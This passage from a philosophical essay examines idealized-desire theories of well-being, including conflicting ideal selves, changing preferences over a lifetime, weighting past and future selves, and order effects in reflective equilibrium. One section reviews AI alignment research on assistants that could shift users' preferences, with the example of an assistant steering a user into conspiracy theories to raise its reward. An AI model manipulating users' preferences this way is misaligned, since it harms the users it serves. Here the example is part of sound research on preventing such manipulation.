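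If a single ideal self could appreciate all these lives, it would give Greenie a list of equally good options and no way to choose among them. Otherwise, she would have several ideal selves as advisors, and the conservationist and the bomber would be horrified by each other.

Horne considers favouring whichever ideal self is most like the actual person, but it isn't obvious whether to measure likeness by how many of her values survive, how strong they are, or how long she has held them. Horne also thinks it is a mistake to treat the nearest self as more truly hers. We idealize people because their present outlook may be badly mistaken, so resembling that outlook is no reason to favour a self. A parliament of idealized selves might reach a decision, but Horne doubts that the actual person could work out what it was or would feel moved to obey it.

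Horne proposes assessing the ideal selves from the perspective of the actual, imperfect person. Ruth should do what one of her ideal selves would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to become if she could survey them all. Horne compares that self to a trustee who uses their own judgment on her behalf instead of just carrying out her present wishes. This differs from letting Ruth choose the procedure, because she would see the people that the procedures produce and how each would organize her life.

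The obvious objection is that the actual Ruth is ignorant and confused. Horne answers that she is choosing only among selves who have passed every test of information and coherence. Suppose Ruth still imagines long afternoons of reading by a window, and partly for that reason picks the self who favours the convent. That self knows about the laundry and wants the convent anyway. Ruth's error can affect which well-informed plan she adopts, but it can't give her a plan that depends on the error. This seems a good answer if the tests are adequate. They don't exclude the bomber, though, and Horne accepts that Greenie might look at that self and feel she had found what she was looking for.

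Another objection is that Ruth could switch between ideal selves whenever it suited her and never be wrong. Horne replies that choosing one changes which ideal selves she has. If Ruth chooses the convent in January and starts looking for a husband in March, she can't defend herself by saying that one of her ideal selves in January favoured family life, because her ideal selves in March are idealizations of a woman who has already committed herself to the convent. One of them may still favour family life, but only after taking into account her commitment and whatever she has invested in it.

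It is harder to see why there should be a fact about which self Ruth would choose. Horne recognizes that the proposal requires such a fact, since the indeterminacy returns without one. But Ruth's choice might depend on the order in which she met the candidates, how they were described and her mood at the time, just as her choice of a method might. If so, Horne has moved the problem from how we produce the idealized selves to how we introduce them to her. A defender could reply that Ruth's real choice would still settle the matter even if no imaginary choice does, but that is a different proposal, because it makes her good depend on something she actually does.

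### Creating a reason

Chang, in *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, explains how a real choice might complete an unsettled answer. Someone is deciding whether to become a philosopher or a trapeze artist. She has investigated both careers, taken advice and become practically certain that her reasons don't favour either. It would be odd for her to pick one arbitrarily, as she might pick a can of soup. Most people would keep deliberating, but it is unclear what is left to deliberate about, since she is already as sure as she needs to be of how her reasons compare.

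Chang answers that deliberation has two stages. In the first, the person weighs her *given* reasons, which she has whether or not she wills them. If those do not settle the choice, she can create a new reason by committing herself to some consideration, such as the thrill of performing under the big top. This new reason, together with her given ones, may give her most reason to join the circus. Chang calls the view hierarchical voluntarism because the will can create reasons only at the second stage.

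A single consideration, such as the thrill, can provide two reasons, one that the person found and one that she made. This may look like counting the thrill twice, but Chang compares it to an apple that exerts both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object.

A commitment is also different from a desire. Chang (2021), in *What is it to be a Rational Agent?*, adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which someone is offered a million dollars to want to eat a saucer of mud for its own sake. She can't produce that desire by willing it, however hard she tries. Chang thinks people do have this sort of control over their commitments.

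If Chang is right, idealizing someone's existing attitudes can't reveal everything about her good. Chang imagines two very poor mothers in the same situation, with the same given reasons. Each has sufficient reason either to keep her only child or to give him up to a loving, wealthy family. One commits herself to the importance she attaches to her son and keeps him, while the other commits herself to the wonderful life he would have and gives him up. Both may do what they have most reason to do. In V = F(p, t, i, o, r), all the inputs could be the same for both women, and their values could still differ because of what each went on to do.

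Chang accepts that such commitments are arbitrary but doesn't think this kind of arbitrariness is objectionable. Ruth could commit herself to the silence of the chapel or to the company of children, and by hypothesis she has no better reason for one than for the other. Similarly, if someone's given reasons favour neither of two ways of tying shoelaces, nothing seems wrong with her creating a reason to use one of them. Chang thinks people object to created reasons because they fear what such reasons might justify. Gerald Cohen, arguing against the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, gives the example of a Mafioso who wills himself a reason to murder a rival. On Chang's view the Mafioso can't do this, because his given reasons already forbid the murder and a created reason can't override them.

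This reply is much less useful to a subjectivist. Chang favours the view that given reasons come from facts about value that don't depend on anyone's desires, and such facts can rule out murder whatever the Mafioso wants. If his given reasons come only from his own idealized desires, they rule out murder only if those desires do. A subjectivist who borrows Chang's account can still say that commitments give reasons only when a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, but for some people those other reasons may leave terrible options open.

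It also seems mysterious that anyone could create a reason by an act of will, as Chang acknowledges in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*. Promising is a more familiar way to acquire a reason, but a promise may only trigger a principle that was already there. Chang's earlier article compares the will to a poor artist who can't paint a beautiful forest scene from nothing but may manage it by colouring in a master's outline. The will may likewise do more within limits than without them. The analogy helps explain why created reasons might lead to sensible results, but it doesn't explain how willing something makes it a reason. A subjectivist could make the more modest claim that if Ruth cares about seeing her commitments through, making one gives her an ordinary desire-based reason to act on it. This is less mysterious, but someone who doesn't care about keeping commitments would gain no such reason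 by making one.

Chang's account also depends on two options being comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. In *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, she rejects the common assumption that such options can't be compared. She thinks they may instead be "on a par". If Ruth's two lives are on a par, she can compare them even though neither is better, so she doesn't have to commit blindly.

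### Making values as well as discovering them

Carlsmith borrows Chang's language to distinguish passive from active ethics. On the passive view, a person deciding what to value is always trying to match an existing standard, whether independent values or the verdict of an idealized self. On the active view, some of her choices help create the standard.

A purely passive subjectivist can get stuck. Suppose a woman should do whatever she would do with full information, and she now has it. She asks what she should do, and the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her situation, but she was waiting for the answer before doing anything. Carlsmith grants that if she manages to act, she will have acted rightly by this definition, and that a theory based on desires may avoid the loop because desires can arise without a decision. The loop therefore doesn't refute subjectivism, but it suggests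 that a person can't settle every question by deferring to a better-informed version of herself. Carlsmith expects that she will need to make choices without that guidance throughout idealization, not only once she has full information.

Carlsmith also goes further than Chang. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self even if every procedure for idealizing him led to it. He treats the procedures' agreement as one more fact for the friend to respond to. On Chang's view, by contrast, someone whose given reasons all favored one option could not create a reason against it.

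If people may reject any idealized self, underdetermination is much less of a problem, but the attitudes of idealized selves no longer determine what is good for people, as the original theory held. Carlsmith largely accepts this. In his preferred version, people can still be wrong about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to various imaginary advisors.

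The remaining worry is that a choice can't fail to meet a standard that it creates. Imagine a man who, in a week of rage, makes revenge the guiding purpose of his life. By his new standard, he has done nothing wrong. Carlsmith says he has no worked-out account of why such choices aren't arbitrary. He expects them to differ from picking between two identical bales of hay, because they don't leave the chooser indifferent. But that difference doesn't address the worry, since the man in a rage isn't indifferent either.

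A better reply is that nobody creates all of his values at once. If the man still loves his daughter, he can judge his new purpose by what revenge would do to her. He can then judge his choice by values that he isn't currently remaking, although he might later remake those too.

Active ethics is also more useful to Ruth than to anyone who has to act on her behalf. If she were in a coma, a guardian could rule out the sea and the office because all her idealized selves do. But he couldn't make her commitment for her. If she were only thirty, she might not yet have made the commitment that, at fifty, she would have been living by for twenty years.

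## Which moment of a life the procedure should start from

If Ruth makes a lasting commitment at thirty-five, an idealized version of her at fifty will take it into account, but an idealized version of her at thirty can't. Sobel based an objection to full-information accounts on this kind of difference. As crazy88's essay explains it, a person's outlook changes throughout her life, so she has a different idealized self for each moment, and these selves may give her conflicting advice.

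Suppose Agnes is eighty and has £90,000 to leave in her will. At twenty she prayed every morning and meant to leave whatever she had to her parish church. By forty-five she had lost her faith and come to dislike the church's influence, and she would have left the money to cancer research. Now she is forgetful but content. She spends most afternoons in the garden of her care home and would like to leave the money for the garden's upkeep. Suppose also that her idealized self would recommend the church if we idealized her at twenty, cancer research if we did so at forty-five, and the garden if we did so at eighty.

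This isn't a problem if there is a good reason to start from one age rather than the others, or if the three selves would agree once they knew enough.

### Whether full information would make her selves agree

*Against utilitarianism* lists one reply to Sobel, that a fully informed person would agree with herself at every other time. crazy88's essay calls this unlikely and says that anyone who believes it needs to argue for it.

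Full information would remove some of the disagreement. Agnes believed in God at twenty and didn't at forty-five, and she can't have been right both times. If the relevant facts include whether God exists, both selves would learn the answer. They would also agree about how many people attend the church and how much good the research is likely to do. But they might still disagree about whether a place for silence and singing matters more than a slightly better chance of a cure.

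Idealized people would also know how their attitudes were going to change, and this might help. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if he marries, and will prefer being married if he doesn't. If he knew this, he might lose interest in marrying, since there seems little point in a marriage he won't want. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, replies that this works only for desires that are conditional on their own persistence, an idea he takes from Derek Parfit. Ideals are usually not like this. For example, Bykvist now wants to be honest in the future, even if by then he has become dishonest and no longer cares about honesty.

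So it matters what sort of wish Agnes had at twenty. If she wanted to support the church only while she belonged to it, learning that she would leave would end the wish. But if she thought worship was worth supporting whether or not she kept her faith, the news might sadden her without changing what she wanted done with the money.

Age itself may also change what people care about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which older people gave increasing priority to meaningful relationships and emotional stability, partly because they felt they had less time left. A twenty-year-old can learn that she will feel this way at eighty, but with sixty years ahead of her, she may not feel it now.

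The effect of full information on Agnes at eighty is especially hard to predict. It would have to restore what she has forgotten, including her reasons for leaving the church, and she might then agree with her forty-five-year-old self. But if she is content in the garden partly because she has forgotten these old quarrels, restoring them may change her outlook. Her selves would then agree only because the procedure had removed one of the outlooks that disagreed.

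A theorist could guarantee agreement by defining ideal desires as those of someone who knows what is objectively desirable and cares about nothing else. Bykvist points out that the desires would then be redundant, because a person's good would be whatever is objectively desirable in her life. Without this guarantee, full information would probably remove many disagreements between Agnes's selves but leave some of the most important ones.

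### The self who makes the choice

Sidgwick's definition starts from what a person would desire *now*, and R. M. Hare held that what it is rational to do at a time depends only on one's desires at that time. If Agnes makes her will at eighty, starting from her present desires favours the garden, assuming that information doesn't change her mind. She has to make the decision, and it would be odd to tell her that she must defer to the girl she once was, whom she barely remembers.

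Brandt's example of a six-year-old boy makes it seem natural to ignore past desires. The boy decides that he would like to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. Nobody planning for his lifetime well-being would give this desire much weight, and at fifty he would have no reason to ride it if he no longer wanted to.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a harder example. When he was young, he most wanted to be a poet, and this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. Later he lost the desire. It doesn't seem that he should write poems in middle age because he wanted to be a poet when he was young, but we can't explain this by calling the desire childish or conditional.

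One explanation is that he had changed his mind about what was worth doing. That would also explain why Agnes could ignore the church at forty-five, when she had considered and rejected her old faith. But by eighty she has stopped thinking about cancer research without ever rejecting it. If we discount past desires because the person has reconsidered them, we can't discount her desire about cancer research. If we discount them just because they are past, it is hard to see why forgetting her reasons should change what is good for her.

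The strongest objection to starting from the moment of choice is that it lets a person disregard her future self. Suppose Agnes, at forty-five, is considering putting her savings into an irrevocable trust for cancer research. She knows that this will leave her in a cheaper home with no garden when she is eighty. If only her present desires count, even fully informed ones, the trust is good for her as long as she cares enough about the research and little enough about her old age. Applied when she is eighty, the same account implies that the trust was bad for her.

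In another of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but expects to lose his ideals as he ages, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. Many readers side with the young man. They might feel differently if he were a selfish youth trying to stop his older self from being generous, which suggests that they side with him because they approve of his ideals rather than because those ideals came first.

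### The self who lives with the result

Bykvist thinks that how good a life is for someone does not depend on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. In his examples, a number represents a person's attitude to a life. It is positive if she likes the life, negative if she dislikes it, and zero if she is neutral. Here is one of his cases, with the lives relabelled.

| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
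|---|---|---|
| If she leads A | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads B | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist shows that two plausible principles contradict each other. By the first, A is better for her because she prefers it whichever life she leads. By the second, B is good for her and A isn't, because she would be glad to be leading B but indifferent to leading A. In that case A can't be better. Bykvist keeps the second principle and rejects the first. On his view, we should compare her attitude to A if she leads A, which is 0, with her attitude to B if she leads B, which is 6, so B is better for her.

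This verdict can be surprising, since she will spend the whole of life B wishing she had A. Bykvist replies that the 6 already accounts for her regret, because it measures her attitude to the life as a whole, including the regret.

His model assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout a life, so it doesn't directly apply to Agnes's changes of mind. But he adds that in a more realistic model, a life could be good even if she didn't like it at all times, provided that the parts she likes make up for the rest. This gives a sensible answer about the trust. The woman who would live without a garden gets a say about those years, and the forty-five-year-old can't simply overrule her.

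Starting from the self who lives with the result is less helpful for the will. The money will be spent after Agnes dies, and by teatime she will have forgotten what the will says. Her last years will be equally pleasant whichever option she chooses, so by this standard the options may all be equally good for her. But the standard leaves out that at twenty and forty-five she wanted the church to survive or patients to recover, not to enjoy the bequest herself.

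The more serious objection is that this approach favours whichever choice makes a person easiest to please. A man who cares only about food and sleep might be more content with his life than a reformed version of him would be with a better one. Bykvist assumes that all the attitudes in his model have already been "laundered", so that only the rational and autonomous ones count. This might exclude such a man's contentment, but then we need a way to distinguish the later selves whose approval counts from those whom the choice has corrupted.

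L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience shows why it is hard to choose a starting moment. Having a child may change someone's values so much that she is delighted to be a parent, even though she would have hated the idea before. Her delight is real, but it depends on values she acquired by having the child. If she decides whether to have a child by her current values, she ignores the person she will become, but deciding by her future values means relying on values she doesn't yet have. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what her new life and preferences would be like.

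That might be good advice for Agnes at twenty, if she were wondering whether to leave home and meet people who would challenge her faith. It is of little use to an idealized Agnes, who already knows how every life would turn out. It doesn't help Agnes at eighty either, because she won't be alive to find out what the bequest achieves.

### The latest or best-informed self

People often trust their older selves because they have seen more. At forty-five, Agnes remembered what it was like to believe and knew what it was like not to, while at twenty she had only known belief. This seems to favour the research over the church.

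Choosing the self with the most knowledge doesn't clearly favour the garden, because Agnes at eighty is the latest self but has forgotten much of what she knew at forty-five. Agnes at sixty-five might be a better choice. But once we idealize these selves, full information makes them all equally knowledgeable, so we can no longer use knowledge to choose between them, even though their values may still differ.

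A theorist could still insist on the latest self, but then Agnes's good would depend on when she happened to die. If she had died at fifty, it would have been good for her, even at twenty, that her money go to cancer research. Because she lived to eighty, it is good for her that it go to the garden. A stroke in her last week might change the answer again. crazy88's essay says that favouring any single moment looks ad hoc, and this seems right about the last moment unless it has some authority besides being last.

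### A weighted combination

The remaining option is to take into account the person's selves at every time. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) noted that a person's ideas of the good at different times may radically conflict, and tried to explain what prudence requires of someone coordinating past, present and future preferences. Richard Pettigrew has since developed a detailed theory of this type.

Pettigrew came to the problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured remaining childless, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adopting. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that he should treat himself as a collective, made up of selves with different values. The collective's utility for an outcome (a number for how much it values that outcome) is a weighted average of the utilities of the selves:

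U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where uₖ(x) is the utility that self k assigns to outcome x, and the weights add up to 1. He then chooses whatever has the highest expected utility by this combined measure.

The answer can depend heavily on the weights. Suppose Agnes's three selves rate the options from 0 to 10.

| Age | Church | Research | Garden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
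| 80 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

We could weight Agnes's selves equally, by how many years she held each outlook, or by how close each self is to who she is now. Suppose she was devout for ten years of her adult life, secular for forty-five, and has been forgetful and content for five. Suppose also that the closeness weights are 10%, 30% and 60%, from the youngest self to the oldest.

| Weighting | Church | Research | Garden |
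|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5.3 | 4.3 | 4.7 |
| Years held | 2.2 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| Closeness to present | 4.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 |

These are all reasonable ways to weight the selves, but each gives a different winner. The second half of Pettigrew's book is about how to set the weights and discusses decisions made on a deathbed.

Another problem is that the ratings all run from 0 to 10, which assumes that getting her best option rather than her worst matters equally to each self. But perhaps Agnes felt twice as strongly about everything at forty-five as she did at twenty or does now. If we double her ratings at forty-five, research wins under equal weights, with an average of 7.7 against 6.0 for the garden and 5.3 for the church. Doubling that self's weight would have the same effect on the ranking, so the weights mean little until we have a common scale for how strongly each self cares.

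Pettigrew defends his theory against the charge that no such scale exists. Bykvist needs similar comparisons and notes that we make them all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how much a self likes something by how strongly she prefers it to something she is indifferent to. This gives each self a natural zero, but we still have to compare the strengths of two selves' preferences. Rough comparisons seem possible, since Agnes may remember that she cared far more about politics at forty-five than she does now. They will sometimes be enough, but not where a moderate change of scale would change the result.

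University of Bristol project notes on the book explain why Pettigrew uses averages. They compare the problem to combining climate scientists' judgments about future sea levels, where averaging is the most popular method. Averaging can cancel out the scientists' errors because they are all estimating the same quantity. The comparison is apt if Agnes's selves are making judgments about an independent good. But if, as subjectivists think, their attitudes determine what is good for her, there are no errors to cancel, and the average needs some other justification, such as fairness between selves.

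Fairness might not be a reason to use an average either. If each option's value is proportional to the money it receives, following the average would mean that Agnes gives all £90,000 to the highest-scoring option, however narrow its lead. Many people would advise her to split the money.

An average also ignores the order of the selves. *Well-Being and Time* compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins in bliss and ends in misery. The two lives may not be equally good even if they contain equal amounts of momentary well-being. This objection to adding up well-being over time also raises a doubt about averaging a person's judgments. If Agnes had been secular first and become devout at forty-five, the equally weighted average would be the same, but it seems relevant which outlook she left behind and why.

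The obvious way to take this into account is to give more weight to outlooks she reached by reflecting on earlier ones. That would favour Agnes at forty-five, who rejected her faith for reasons, over Agnes at eighty, who merely forgot those reasons. This seems the most promising weighting, but it requires us to distinguish changes that improve a person's values from changes that merely replace them, and we can't do that from facts about her age.

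### Assistants that can change the preferences they serve

Designers of AI assistants face the same choice, but an assistant may also influence which self its user becomes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

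Researchers usually represent what a user wants with a reward function, which scores each step of the assistant's behaviour. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with the user's state of mind, and let the assistant's actions affect that state. They compared eight criteria for what the assistant should maximize.

| Criterion | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each moment's self, for that moment | Encourages the assistant to make people easier to please |
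| Final reward | The last self | Ignores objections from every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The first self | Can lock in early preferences or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts | The selves who would have existed without the assistant | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time | Each moment's self, provided the assistant doesn't alter how preferences develop | May leave almost nothing for the assistant to do |
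| Myopic | The present self, looking one step ahead | Limits the assistant and still allows some influence |
| Privileged | One self or standard chosen as correct | Requires someone to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self, none of whom may do worse than under inaction | May rule out everything except inaction |

The first criterion goes wrong in Bob's case. He doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if his assistant shows him some, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. By the third exposure, the total is higher than if the assistant had left him alone. The final-reward criterion is worse, because it favours manipulating Bob even if the assistant acts only once. Carroll and colleagues compared this criterion to the standard way of training chatbots on human feedback,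 in which people judge an answer after they have read it.

Relying on Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out uninterested in conspiracy theories, but if he started out as a conspiracy theorist, the assistant would try to keep him one, even if he later changed his mind. Relying on initial preferences might also push someone away from them. In an example adapted from Parfit's poet, Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that relies on his initial preferences would talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, although he would then score every step at −10.

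Most people will say we should trust Bob's original preferences, but Carroll and colleagues point out that another story with exactly the same mathematics can make the assistant's influence look welcome. For example, the assistant might introduce a man to opera instead of conspiracy theories. The scores can be the same in both stories, so we can't use them to tell which change is an improvement.

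The last criterion in the table, ParetoUD, avoids this question by requiring that every possible self find the assistant's behaviour at least as good as inaction. If several policies pass, the assistant must choose one that can't be improved for any self without making another worse off. Suppose Agnes's existing will, written when she was forty-five, leaves everything to cancer research. If all three selves count, the assistant must leave the will alone, because her middle-aged self would consider any change worse. If she has no will, and the money would otherwise go to a cousin whom all three selves detest, then leaving it to the church, the research or the garden would pass, and the criterion would give no way to choose between them.

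Carroll and colleagues use these deliberately simple examples to prove that each criterion can fail, not to estimate how often it would. Their model also can't directly represent someone's preferences about how her preferences should change. For example, Agnes at forty-five might have been glad to have lost her faith but dreaded losing her memory.

Limits on how an assistant may change a person are central to Kanwal and Tran's 2026 proposal. The assistant tries to improve the user's well-being over a whole course of events, subject to five constraints called meta-preferences. One of these, reflective endorsement, judges the course of events by the preferences the user has at the end. The assistant fails if she would then much prefer some readily available alternative. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the verdict depends on which moment counts as the end, and suggest that one could instead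 require approval over a longer period.

For Agnes, an assessment at forty-five would favour the research, and one at eighty would favour the garden, if anything. At eighty she is so easily contented that she might endorse any bequest, and the constraint would then rule out very little.

The other constraints are meant to prevent an assistant from producing this kind of approval. The assistant must not create too much conflict between the user's short-term wants and her deeper values, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. It must also limit how far and how fast it moves her preferences away from how they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. This would stop an assistant from talking Agnes into loving the garden, but it wouldn't prevent her from forgetting the church, because she would have forgotten it without the assistant too.

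Under the last constraint, the assistant should preserve the user's options when her preferences are uncertain, in conflict or unstable. When Agnes is forty-five, this would be a good reason not to set up the irrevocable trust, and when she is eighty it would be a reason to make a will she can still change. But the money has to go somewhere when she dies, so whoever drafts the will must decide beforehand which of her selves to follow.

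## Whether the order of reflection changes where it ends

Choosing a starting moment fixes the desires and beliefs an idealized Ruth begins with, but she still has to work through them in some order. If several of her judgments conflict, the conflict she settles first may affect what is left to settle.

### Three judgments in two orders

Suppose that Ruth, at thirty, has three judgments about her future, each with a strength between 0 and 1.

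- **A (0.5):** she should keep travelling.
- **B (0.6):** she should enter the convent.
- **C (0.7):** she should have children.

Suppose Ruth judges that she should travel (A), that she should become a nun (B), and that she should have children (C). A conflicts with B, because the nuns rarely leave the convent, and B also conflicts with C. A and C are compatible, since she could travel with her children. Whenever Ruth considers two conflicting judgments, she drops the weaker one.

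If she compares A and B first, she drops A. She then compares B with C and drops B, which leaves only C. If she compares B and C first, she drops B. Nothing then conflicts with A, so she keeps A and C. She starts with the same judgments and follows the same rule each time, but she gives up travelling in only one order.

This is easy to fix. In the first order, Ruth gave up travelling for the sake of the convent and then gave up the convent too, so she no longer has a reason not to travel. If she reviews the judgments she dropped and readmits any that are compatible with those she kept, she readmits A, and both orders end with A and C.

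With more judgments, Ruth may need a slightly stronger rule. Suppose she also thinks that the world is too dangerous to bring a child into (D, with strength 0.8), which conflicts only with C. If she compares A with B and then C with D, she keeps B and D and enters the convent. If she compares B with C and then C with D, she keeps A and D and goes travelling. She can't readmit B in the second case, because it conflicts with A. She could instead let a dropped judgment return whenever it is stronger than every kept judgment it conflicts with. B is stronger than A, so it would then replace A, and she would enter the convent either way.

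Under this rule, the order of reflection can't change where it ends as long as the strengths stay fixed and no two conflicting judgments are equally strong. The strongest judgment always survives, and every judgment that conflicts with it is dropped. The strongest of the remaining judgments then survives for the same reason, and so on.

Order does change the outcome if two rivals are equally strong and considering one of them makes it stronger. Suppose B and C both start at 0.6, and whichever Ruth considers first gains 0.1, perhaps because she thinks of reasons for it and grows attached to them. If she considers the convent first, it rises to 0.7 and she drops the idea of having children. The reverse happens if she considers children first. Readmission doesn't help, because the judgment she dropped conflicts with one that is now stronger. With a gain of 0.1, order decides between any two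 rivals whose strengths differ by less than 0.1.

Ruth might also never settle. If the most recently considered judgment always gained enough to overtake its rival, she would change her mind every time she reconsidered. A forum comment from 2013, *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”*, raises both possibilities for moral reflection in general. A person might reach different end points depending on the order in which she considers arguments, or she might never reach one because she keeps wandering between positions.

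### Different starting points or the process itself

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with reflective equilibrium (the fit between a person's judgments and principles). In a 2010 paper, Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued that people could follow the method perfectly and still fail to converge because they started with different judgments. They granted, for the sake of argument, that a person with a given starting point would reach only one equilibrium.

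As Freivogel (2023) explains in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, Bonevac (2004) and McPherson (2015) argue that the process of reflection can itself cause divergence, because the result can depend on the order in which a person makes adjustments or on which of several permissible adjustments she makes.

The difference matters to subjectivists. If all the divergence came from starting points, Ruth and her brother might have different goods, which subjectivists expect, but each would still have only one. If the process also causes divergence, Ruth alone could have several sets of values on reflection, even if her starting desires and information stayed the same.

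In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (*Ergo*, 2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter agree with Kelly and McGrath that people may fail to converge but reject their explanation. They argue that people can diverge even from the same starting point, because the method leaves them choices about how to reconcile principles and cases.

They test this with simulated agents. Each case is a string of yes-or-no answers about its features, and a principle consists of a central case and a tolerance. If the central case is YYYN and the tolerance is one feature in four, the agent accepts YYYN and the four cases that differ from it in one place. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition clashes with the principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or choose a new central case.

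Suppose this agent has an intuition that it should accept NYYY, which differs from YYYN in two places. It can bring NYYY under its principle by changing the central case to either NYYN or YYYY, and the two changes are equally small. But two agents who choose differently will each accept five cases and share only two of them.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran simulations with communities of ten agents and cases with five features. There were 128 possible equilibria, leaving aside agents who accept or reject everything. When the agents started with different principles, they ended in close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same principle diverged less, but their divergence grew as they had intuitions about more of the cases, because each clash between principle and intuition gave them another choice. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only if they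 also had the same habits for resolving clashes, ranked the features in the same order of importance, had intuitions about the same proportion of cases, and considered the cases in the same order. Considering the cases in different orders increased the divergence.

These results support the claim that a shared starting point isn't enough, but the model probably exaggerates the effect of early choices because its agents never reconsider a case once they have accepted or rejected it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter made this simplification to guarantee that every agent reached an equilibrium, but it also prevents the kind of correction that let Ruth go back to travelling after she rejected the convent. Agents who could reopen old cases might diverge less, though some of them might never finish.

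### A model in which everything is open to revision

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, developed a model without this restriction. An agent begins with initial commitments, C₀, the sentences she accepts about a topic. She tries to systematize them with a theory T, a set of principles. A fixed stock of valid arguments determines what the principles imply. The agent can accept a sentence, reject it or take no view, and can revise any commitment later.

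She judges each combination of commitments C and theory T by a weighted score:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀).

The three parts of the score are as follows.

- **Account (A)** measures how well the theory's implications match her current commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something she hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity (S)** is higher for theories that imply a lot from few principles.
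- **Faithfulness (F)** falls when she drops or denies an initial commitment, but not when she adds a new one.

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F can't be negative and must add up to 1. The agent first finds the theory that scores highest with her present commitments. She then keeps that theory and finds the commitments that score highest with it. She alternates between these steps until neither changes anything. The score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations, so she always reaches an end point. That end point may not be the best combination overall, since she never revises her theory and her commitments at the same time.

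Freivogel illustrates the process with three judgments about killing one person to save five. The agent thinks a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, and a bystander must not push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five workmen. But she thinks a bystander may divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one workman instead of five. The principle that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing one implies her first two judgments but contradicts the third. With weights of 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, she adopts the principle and concludes that the bystander must not divert the trolley.

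In another example, Beisbart and colleagues show how one starting point can lead to two very different end points. The topic has seven sentences, and the agent initially accepts numbers 3 to 7. Sentence 1 implies 3, 4 and 5 but rules out 6, while sentence 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 but rules out 4. Either could serve as a simple theory covering three of her five commitments, but she can't consistently accept both. The two positions she could reach have equal scores, so the computer's random choices determine where she ends up. These positions agree about only one of the seven sentences and contradict each other about four.

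Ruth faced a similar tie between the convent and children. Freivogel points out that ties are the only source of path dependence in this model, because the agent compares all the possible theories in one step and all the possible sets of commitments in the next. The agent doesn't go through her judgments one at a time, so their order can't affect the result. Simulations with this model therefore show how much divergence can remain without the problem that Ruth had with A, B and C.

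### How often reflection reaches a single end point

Beisbart and colleagues ran 500 simulations with random initial commitments on their seven-sentence topic, and 95% of the end points had the highest possible score. In another 500 runs, they varied the weights at random instead, and the figure was 88%. So the process usually ends at a position with the highest possible score, but more than one position may have that score.

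Freivogel tested this with 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and five to eight arguments connecting them. He gave each topic two random sets of initial commitments, for a total of 26,000 starting points, and used the same weights as in the trolley example. He counted only end points that had the highest possible score and where the theory implied exactly the agent's commitments.

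Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one end point of this kind. Of those, 10,440 (77%) led to only one. The other 23% led to more than one, even though the runs differed only in how the computer broke ties.

Freivogel then looked at the 2,444 topics for which each of the two starting points led to exactly one such end point. The two end points were the same in 648 of these topics, or 27%. In the other 73%, only the initial commitments could explain the disagreement. This gives some support to both sides of the dispute. The process alone can produce several answers, but in these simulations different starting points caused divergence much more often.

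The 77% figure leaves out nearly half of the starting points because they never led to an end point that met Freivogel's standard. He excludes them because an agent who falls short of the standard can still improve, so her position can't show that reflective equilibrium justifies conflicting views. That is reasonable for a theory of justification, but a theory of well-being has to determine what is good for Ruth even if her reflection ends short of the standard.

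Agents who end at different points may still be closer to each other than when they started. Two sets of commitments are compatible if an agent could combine them without contradiction. Only 7% of pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31% at the end. Average similarity rose from 0.46 to 0.57, where 1 means identical. But 17% of the initially compatible pairs became incompatible. This happened when only an unwieldy theory could cover both agents' commitments, so each agent chose a neater theory that contradicted the other's.

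To see how widely the answers could vary, Freivogel also took 30 topics and started from every non-empty set of commitments that contained no flat contradiction, which gave 2,186 sets per topic. In the median topic, 870 of these sets reached an end point that met his standard, but there were only 22 different end points, so the process rules out most positions. Yet in every topic, the end points together included every sentence and its negation. A single starting point almost never led to this full range, which occurred in only 8 of 30,879 individual simulations.

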